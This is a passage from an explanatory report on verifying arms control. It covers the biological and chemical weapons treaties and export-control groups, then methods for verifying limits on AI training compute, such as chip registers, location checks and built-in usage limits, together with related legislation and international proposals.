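Iran and Russia have raised the most objections, and their ministers agreed before the August session to cooperate more closely on the convention. In February, after three years of talks, Russia described a discussion of the text as a "first reading" (CBW Events, *Slow progress at the Eighth Session and some reflections on science advice*, 2026). Russia's procedural objections also reduced the parties' annual meeting in December 2025 to a single day with no discussion of substance (CBW Events, *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations*, 2025). None of the dozen or so delegations that spoke there explicitly supported Russia.

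Some disputes have come from countries other than Russia and Iran. In August the United States objected to letting non-parties, such as the EU, contribute to a fund for poorer countries. It also wanted to delete a reference to a Chinese-backed code of conduct for scientists. The United States and Iran both asked for more time on another paragraph.

The United States has proposed using AI to check compliance. It hosted a discussion of the idea in December 2025, when CBW Events found many aspects unresolved, and another with Germany in August 2026. According to UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, the organisers separated near-term uses from those that need more mature models and better data. AI might spot suspicious patterns in trade records or scientific papers without anyone entering a factory, which would avoid the companies' main objection, but the accused government could still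 deny everything.

The working group's last five days of meetings were scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027. Bencini warned in August that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates were already asking whether another forum might work better, and CBW Events suggests the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons in war.

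### How inspectors check chemical plants

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, states promise to destroy their chemical weapons and never make more. As with biological weapons, the ban depends on what a chemical is intended for. But the treaty also lists chemicals in schedules, with threshold quantities that determine which plants a state must report and which ones inspectors may visit.

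| Group | Example and its civilian use | Declare above, per year | Routine inspection above, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent; almost none | 100 g in most cases | All declared sites |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol; inks and dyes | 1 tonne for most | 10 tonnes for most |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene; plastics | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | Much of the industry's output | 200 tonnes, or 30 for some types | 200 tonnes |

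The thresholds are based on how much an army needs. Thiodiglycol becomes mustard gas in one step, and a tonne of it yields at most 1.3 tonnes of the gas. A plant just below the inspection threshold of 10 tonnes a year could therefore make about 13 tonnes of mustard gas a year. Iraq told UN inspectors that it had used about 1,800 tonnes against Iran, more than a hundred times that plant's yearly output.

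The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) employs about 500 people and carries out about 240 industrial inspections in a normal year. A Schedule 2 plant gets 48 hours' notice. Inspectors compare its records with its declaration and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. If they take a sample, they can set their equipment to report only whether a listed chemical is present, so they don't have to learn what else the plant makes. No member state has ever used its right to demand a "challenge" inspection of any site in another member's territory, which the OPCW's executive council can stop only by a three-quarters vote.

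The OPCW verified the destruction of the last declared stockpile in 2023. Undeclared weapons have been a bigger problem. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared its weapons. Inspectors thought these had been destroyed by 2016, but OPCW investigations later found that Syria had kept using chemical weapons. No one was able to make Syria comply before its government fell. The new government promised in 2025 to help dismantle what remained.

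### Why chemistry got inspectors

Chemical companies helped design the inspections. They met governments at a conference in Canberra in 1989, opened plants for trial inspections and negotiated rules to protect confidential information. They had a reputation to repair after Western firms supplied Iraq. The treaty also restricts trade in scheduled chemicals with states that have not joined, and the American chemical association estimated that its members could lose $600 million a year in exports if the United States did not join. The Senate approved the treaty in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26.

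Timing also helped the chemical weapons talks. The Soviet Union accepted short-notice inspections in 1987, and negotiators finished the text in 1992, when relations between Washington and Moscow were unusually good. The biological protocol, by contrast, reached its last stage under a new American administration that disliked most arms control treaties.

The technical difference between chemical and biological weapons probably mattered most, because it explains much of the industry's behaviour. PhRMA supported the chemical treaty in 1997 but opposed random visits under the biological protocol, so its members were not against all inspections. A chemical inspector can learn a lot by measuring how many tonnes a site holds. Germs multiply, so an inspector who finds a negligible stock learns little about how much there will be a week later. Bacteria that double every half hour grow from a gram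 to a kilogram in about five hours if they have enough food.

Biological agents can also kill in much smaller amounts than chemical ones. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment estimated in 1993 that 100 kg of anthrax spores, spread over Washington on a calm night, could kill one to three million people, while a tonne of sarin would kill 3,000 to 8,000. The anthrax estimate assumes skilled dispersal, which the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo failed to achieve that same year. Even so, any limit on anthrax high enough to leave medical research alone would also allow enough for a weapon.

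Biological inspection can still be useful, as the case of Iraq's growth medium showed. But this made the protocol's benefits less certain than the CWC's, while companies feared a larger loss. With better timing, countries might have agreed on a biological protocol, though probably one much weaker than the CWC.

### The Australia Group

Iraq began using chemical weapons against Iran in 1983, and a UN team confirmed it the following year. Iraq had bought many of the ingredients from Western companies, mostly legally. Several governments responded with export controls, but their lists differed, so a buyer refused in one country could try another. Australia invited other suppliers to compare lists, and 15 countries and the European Commission met in Brussels in June 1985. The group added biological items in the early 1990s and now consists of 42 countries and the EU.

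The Australia Group's common lists cover weapon ingredients, dangerous organisms and equipment such as fermenters of 20 litres or more. As in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, members agree that if one of them has refused a sale, the others will consult it before approving the same sale.

Countries outside the Australia Group complain that its controls break a promise. The parties to the BWC promised to allow the "fullest possible exchange" of biological materials and equipment for peaceful purposes, and the chemical treaty contains a similar promise. Iran, for example, accepts inspections under the chemical treaty but still faces refusals from suppliers in other member countries. The group's members said in 1992 that they would review their controls with the aim of removing them for states that complied, but they have largely kept them.

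Members reply that both treaties also forbid them to help anyone acquire these weapons, and that a licence requirement is not a ban. The BWC's review conferences have said that parties should not use the duty to prevent proliferation as a reason to restrict peaceful trade, but they have also called for effective national export controls.

This dispute has been among the hardest to settle in the working group. Importers want to be able to challenge refusals, while exporters insist that they alone decide. India and Norway led the search for a compromise in August 2026 and found "a very slim and a very narrow landing zone". India had criticised the Australia Group for years before joining it in 2018, so it was well placed to help. The delegations settled one paragraph on restrictions by rewriting it to recall what earlier conferences had said.

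### Consensus with and without Russia

Comparing Wassenaar with the Australia Group is a rough test of why Wassenaar is deadlocked. The two groups have many members in common and both decide by consensus, but only Wassenaar includes Russia. If the consensus rule alone caused the deadlock, the Australia Group should be deadlocked too.

The Australia Group has kept adding controls. In January 2023 the United States put into law the group's decisions of 2021 and 2022, which included controls on four marine toxins. The EU's 2025 list added peptide synthesisers, which could be used to make toxins, and its 2026 list added more of the group's controls. Meanwhile, Russia has vetoed new items in all three of the regimes it belongs to, according to SIPRI.

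| Body | Russia a member? | How it decides | Record since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia Group | No | Consensus | New controls adopted |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Yes | Consensus | Some controls adopted; chip and quantum proposals blocked |
| BWC working group | Yes | Consensus | No final report by August 2026 |
| OPCW | Yes | Two-thirds vote if consensus fails | Decisions pass over Russian objections |

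The OPCW, by contrast, includes Russia but can decide by vote. In 2018 its members voted 82 to 24, with Russia against, to give it the power to identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. In 2023 Russia failed to win re-election to the executive council. So either keeping Russia out or allowing votes seems to be enough to prevent deadlock.

The test is rough because the items differ. Few companies earn much from marine toxins, and no government is trying to hold back a rival's economy by controlling them. A proposal to restrict AI chips might divide the Australia Group's members too, as one divided Wassenaar's Western members. Russia also isn't the only country that uses a veto, since the United States ended the protocol talks in 2001.

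Excluding a country that objects also works only for some kinds of agreement. Suppliers can keep an export control list without Russia if Russia sells little of what is on it, but a biological weapons protocol without Russia would not bind the country that inherited the largest secret biological weapons programme ever found.

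## Telling civil from military use, and checking compliance

Inspectors can measure plutonium in kilograms and the ingredients of nerve agents in tonnes, but a visit to a vaccine plant under the draft biological protocol might have told them almost nothing. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe trace such differences to two properties of a technology that together determine how hard an agreement is to check.

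### Distinguishability and integration

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by whether the military and civilian versions look different, whether states develop them differently, whether states deploy them differently, and how long it takes to convert one into the other. A battleship's guns and armour set it apart from a cargo ship, but an enrichment plant looks much the same whether it makes reactor fuel or bomb material.

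Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use a technology. It is low for nuclear technology, which does a few important jobs at great cost, and high for drones, which have many uses. An inspector in a drone factory might learn trade secrets about commercial models, and also how many military drones the country could build in a war.

States need more information to catch cheating when a technology's civil and military uses are hard to tell apart, and sharing that information does more damage when the technology is widely used.

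| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to distinguish** | Few obstacles: long-range missiles after 1970 | States limit inspections or rely on their own intelligence: warships, aircraft |
| **Military use hard to distinguish** | Intrusive inspections that states can accept: nuclear technology | The "dead zone", with almost no agreements: cyber weapons, modern drones, satellites |

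Some arms control falls into a "dead zone", where any inspection thorough enough to catch cheating would also expose secrets. The United States and the Soviet Union faced this problem when they tried to ban anti-satellite weapons between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to put the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons, and the Americans could not find a way to prove that it was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections might disclose too much about American military and civilian satellites. In 1987, however, the same two governments agreed to intrusive inspections of medium-range missiles.

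Civil and military uses of a technology can also become easier to tell apart over time. In the mid-1960s the United States proposed freezing missile numbers and wanted to inspect both missile and space-launch sites, because Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch pads. Moscow refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos while space rockets still launched from large open sites, so Washington stopped asking for inspections and the two sides agreed on limits.

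Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 technologies, some in two periods, for a total of 29 cases. They count 23 as strong support for their theory. However, they made all these judgements themselves, and only five cases fall in the dead zone. One is motor vehicles, over which they record no negotiations, so the lack of a treaty is weak evidence about inspections. Another is biological weapons, which did lead to a treaty, but one without inspectors. Their best evidence is the satellite case, because the archives show officials rejecting agreements for the reasons the theory gives.

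### Where AI chips and models fit

Vaynman and Volpe left chips out of their data because a microprocessor is a component, not a weapon. By their criteria, AI chips are widely used and their military and civil uses are hard to tell apart, so a promise not to use them for military purposes would fall in what they call the "dead zone", where arms control is least likely.

But an agreement need not mention military use. Governments could limit the size of every training run, regardless of who ordered it or why. An inspector would then need to know how much computing took place, but not what it was for. Vaynman and Volpe describe a similarly narrow rule in the nuclear case, where the treaty bans weapons but allows enrichment under inspection.

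The largest training runs are also much rarer than AI in general. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reckons that international rules could concentrate on five to ten companies. He notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three suppliers, while each dual-use item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has 6 to 59 manufacturers. A limit on the largest runs may therefore be closer to the nuclear case than to the satellite one. How close depends partly on whether civil and military customers share data centres. If a cloud company's data centre serves both a hospital and a defence ministry, an inspector checking one customer may learn about the other.

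AI models fit the dead zone better than chips do, since a model's file is easy to copy and the same model can serve both defenders and attackers. Vaynman and Volpe also put military AI in the dead zone and call the obstacles insurmountable, but only in their conclusion and without a case study. They suggest that states try to manage behaviour instead of capabilities, and acknowledge that states could then respond only after the damage was done. The planned incident channel between the United States and China fits this approach, since it doesn't require either government to admit inspectors.

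The AI talks so far are a poor test of the theory because they have not reached the question of inspections, as the superpowers' talks on anti-satellite weapons did. At the Geneva conference of November 2026, delegations were still arguing about the word "negotiate". Governments may be refusing at this early stage because they foresee trouble over inspections, but Russia's stated reasons concerned definitions and existing law.

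### What an inspector of a data centre can see

Suppose an agreement required states to report every training run of more than 10²⁵ operations, the level above which EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. An inspector counts 10,000 H100s at a data centre whose owner says it rents computing time to banks and universities.

**The chip count** gives the site's maximum output. At full speed, 10,000 H100s can do about 9.9 × 10¹⁸ 16-bit operations per second. Training runs achieve only part of the peak. At 40 percent, the site would reach the limit in

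**10²⁵ ÷ (9.9 × 10¹⁸ × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days.**

The owner could therefore break the limit between two monthly visits. The count does not reveal whether this has happened.

The electricity meter shows how busy the site has been. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or very roughly 1.4 kilowatts with its share of servers and cooling, so the site would use about 14 megawatts at full load. A month at that level would be consistent with a large training run, but also with climate simulation or financial modelling. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that nobody has published how often power data would raise a false alarm. Small runs would not show up in the power data at all. Training BLOOM, an open model released in 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts, or 1 percent of this site's full load.

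A site's network layout shows whether its chips can work as one machine. A large training run spreads a single calculation over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so fast links across the whole hall suggest a site built for training. A company that only runs finished models can usually manage with fast links inside smaller groups of chips. This clue is getting weaker. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections. The computers that trained one of these models, INTELLECT-1, synchronised only once every 38 minutes.

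**Billing records** show who the customers are and how many hours they bought. Researchers have combined such records with power and network data to train software that recognises AI training with 95 percent accuracy. Most of the jobs it flags may still be false alarms. If 20 of 1,000 jobs are large training runs and the software is wrong 5 percent of the time either way, it will flag 19 of the 20 and 49 of the other 980. Nobody has systematically tested it on an operator who is trying to fool it. A customer can also divide the work among several providers. Training the language model BLOOM took 5.8 × 10²³ operations, which could appear in the records as 58 unrelated jobs of 10²² each.

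After the visit, the inspector may know that one customer kept most of the chips busy for a month, but not whether the result forecasts the weather or plans air strikes. To find out, the inspector would have to see the code, the training data or the finished model. A model's weights, though, are often its developer's most valuable secret and fit on a few hard drives, so anyone free to examine them could also steal them.

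### Proposed remedies and their maturity

Engineers have proposed ways to answer the inspector's questions without revealing the secrets. Ansari assessed 20 mechanisms, and the table gives his ratings for the main ones.

| Mechanism | What it would do | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Record who owns each chip | Needs engineering but no new research |
| Location check by software | Show roughly where a chip is | Needs engineering but no new research |
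| Signed report | Prove how much computing a chip did | Needs research |
| Built-in allowance | Stop the chip when its permitted computing runs out | Needs research |
| Built-in limit on links | Keep chips from forming a large cluster | Speculative |

A chip register would assign each chip an ID at the factory and track it until it is scrapped, much as nuclear material accounting tracks fuel. Starting one would be fairly easy because fewer than two dozen plants worldwide made the most advanced types of chip in 2023. Owners could still move chips without reporting it, so a register would also need spot checks or a way to locate chips remotely.

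Location checks work because no signal can travel faster than light. A server in a known place sends a chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is at most 750 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem closer without extracting the key. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

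#### The Chip Security Act

American legislators want to make such checks compulsory. The original version of the US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported AI chips. A July draft, the US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), extended the deadline to a year. It also required chips to be "secured by" a verification mechanism rather than "outfitted with" one, which seems to leave more room for measures outside the chip. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. The bill would also require chipmakers to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

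The Senate put the bill into its version of the annual defence act, although the Trump administration had not endorsed it by November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* cites unnamed sources saying that the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed on 3 December to keep it in the final version. Both houses still had to pass the package, as Congress has done every year for half a century. The text now reportedly allows either location tracking or "inventory monitoring", but an owner's report of its stock is weaker evidence than a chip's response from a known distance.

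Nvidia and other companies had argued through an industry group that tracking was untested and might not be feasible. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require foreign "neoclouds", smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to install its own chip-tracking software. This makes it hard to keep objecting on technical grounds, at least for customers who cooperate.

The Act would let a seller check its buyers. China would gain no right to check anything in the United States, so the Act would help enforce export controls but not verify a mutual agreement.

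#### Signed reports and built-in limits

Nvidia fuses a secret key into each H100 chip at manufacture, and the chip uses the key to prove to cloud customers that it is running approved software. The same technique could let a chip sign a statement of how many operations it has performed. Ansari notes that current versions do not yet cover work spread over many chips, so they cannot be used for large training runs. Also, the H100's existing counters are meant for debugging, and software on the machine can access them.

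Another method would check the training run. The developer saves a copy of the model at regular intervals and gives the inspector only a short digital fingerprint of each copy. Later the inspector picks a stretch of the run at random, and the developer repeats it on a computer that both trust. If the new fingerprint matches the original, the declared run probably took place as described, and the inspector never takes the model away. To show that there were no undeclared runs, the developer would also have to account for every chip's time.

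Vaynman and Volpe assume that an inspector who detects more also learns more secrets. A signed report could let the inspector detect more without learning them. If this worked at scale, limits on computing might no longer fall in their dead zone.

A chip with a built-in usage allowance would count down as it worked and stop at zero unless it received a new signed licence. In one design, 10,000 small blocks spread across the chip would each check the licence, so that an attacker could not disable the limit by cutting one circuit. Each block would need up to 40,000 transistors, for a total of up to 400 million, or half a percent of the H100's 80 billion.

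The feature would take up little chip area, but Ansari cites an estimate that it would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips. On that estimate, a programme that started at the end of 2026 would be effective between 2032 and the end of 2034.

### Objections and replies

A chip's owner can physically tamper with it, which an attacker on a cloud service cannot do. Ansari replies that the risk depends on the attacker. Most companies would attack the software, which signed updates can largely prevent. A state's laboratory can rewire a chip, but doing this to thousands of them would be too slow to be practical. A state could do more by planting a flaw at the factory.

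Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose testing one finished device in every 1,000. If a state had corrupted 1,000 devices, the chance of testing at least one of them would be 63 percent (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and for 5,000 devices it would be over 99 percent. That should deter a state that needs thousands of chips for a secret training run. It does little to prevent the theft of a model, for which Aarne and Petrie concede a single corrupted device might be enough.

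A buyer also has to trust that whoever designed the device has not built in a back door. China raised this worry about the H20 about two months after the first version of the Chip Security Act appeared. Aarne and Petrie suggest fitting two security processors, one from each rival bloc, and letting the chip proceed only if their outputs match. This might raise the cost of the security hardware from about 5 percent of the chip's cost to about 10 percent. They leave the details for later, and both blocs would still have to trust the casing around the two processors.

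A device that lets someone switch off a chip from abroad creates a political problem that engineering cannot solve. Some proposals would require several governments to approve each shutdown, but this would reassure China only if China were one of those governments.

Even a simple register would show a rival how much computing power a country has and where it is located. Vaynman and Volpe point out that an adversary could use this information to choose targets in a war. A neutral body could keep the register and publish only totals, but the major powers would have to trust it not to leak the details. Signed reports would do more to keep models secret than a register would to keep locations secret.

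Older chips lack these devices, and Nvidia alone ships millions more AI chips without them each year. Aarne and Petrie would register the existing stock, watch for large stockpiles and probably exempt consumer graphics cards. The stock will keep growing until every new chip has the device. After that the problem shrinks, because old chips fall behind the newest ones within a few years.

**Falling computing needs.** Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computing. If the amount needed halved every year, a given ability would take 45 to 256 times less computing by the time built-in limits were widespread, 5½ to 8 years from now. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that experts lower the limit whenever a model matches earlier performance with less computing. But a lower limit would affect more universities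 and ordinary businesses. Adapting an existing model typically takes less than 1 percent of the computing used to train it, so no workable limit would prevent such adaptation.

Belfield accepts that large gains in efficiency would make his proposals "much less motivating". The objection is weaker against a limit meant only to slow the most advanced models, because their developers use efficiency gains to build more capable models with the same chips. He estimates that the largest training run possible in 2030 would need about 5 gigawatts, roughly the output of the largest nuclear power plants, and nobody could hide a run that large. Limits on computing may therefore slow the most advanced models without stopping older dangerous abilities from spreading.

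### An agency, a chip agreement and a global pause

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA. It would share research and the benefits of AI, set safety rules and eventually audit data centres. He expected it to grow out of the network of safety institutes and the AI summits. That has since become harder, because the summits dropped their plan for common risk thresholds after Seoul and the network has never included China. The agency would also need the United States, which rejects global governance of AI, to let an international body check its companies, and China to open its laboratories to foreign inspectors.

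Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would work like the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Only states certified by an agency could import the most advanced chips. Belfield would begin with serial numbers and a register, then add random audits and, later, features built into the chips. China could get advanced chips in return for accepting certification, a bargain that current controls don't offer. But the United States would have to sell its best chips to a certified China, which its controls aim to prevent, and China would have to accept foreign certification for chips that it is trying to replace with its own. The offer might appeal more to smaller importers, particularly those that now need American licences but have no say in the terms.

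Al Ramiah and colleagues, one of whom works for the campaign group PauseAI, make the most far-reaching proposal. Their "Compute Pause Button" would combine a global register, chips that halt at a set number of operations, and quotas on chip production. It would require the American and Chinese governments to stop their own companies at the same point, and Taiwan and South Korea to cap an industry on which their economies depend. They do not assume that the political will or the technology exists yet.

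Secretary-General Guterres said in 2023 that he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA. The UN advisory body that proposed the scientific panel considered the idea in 2024 and did not recommend it for the time being. Ansari, writing in April 2026, described the international proposals as conceptual or in early negotiation. Governments have since adopted no text at the summits or the United Nations that creates any of the three institutions, and neither Washington nor Beijing has endorsed one.
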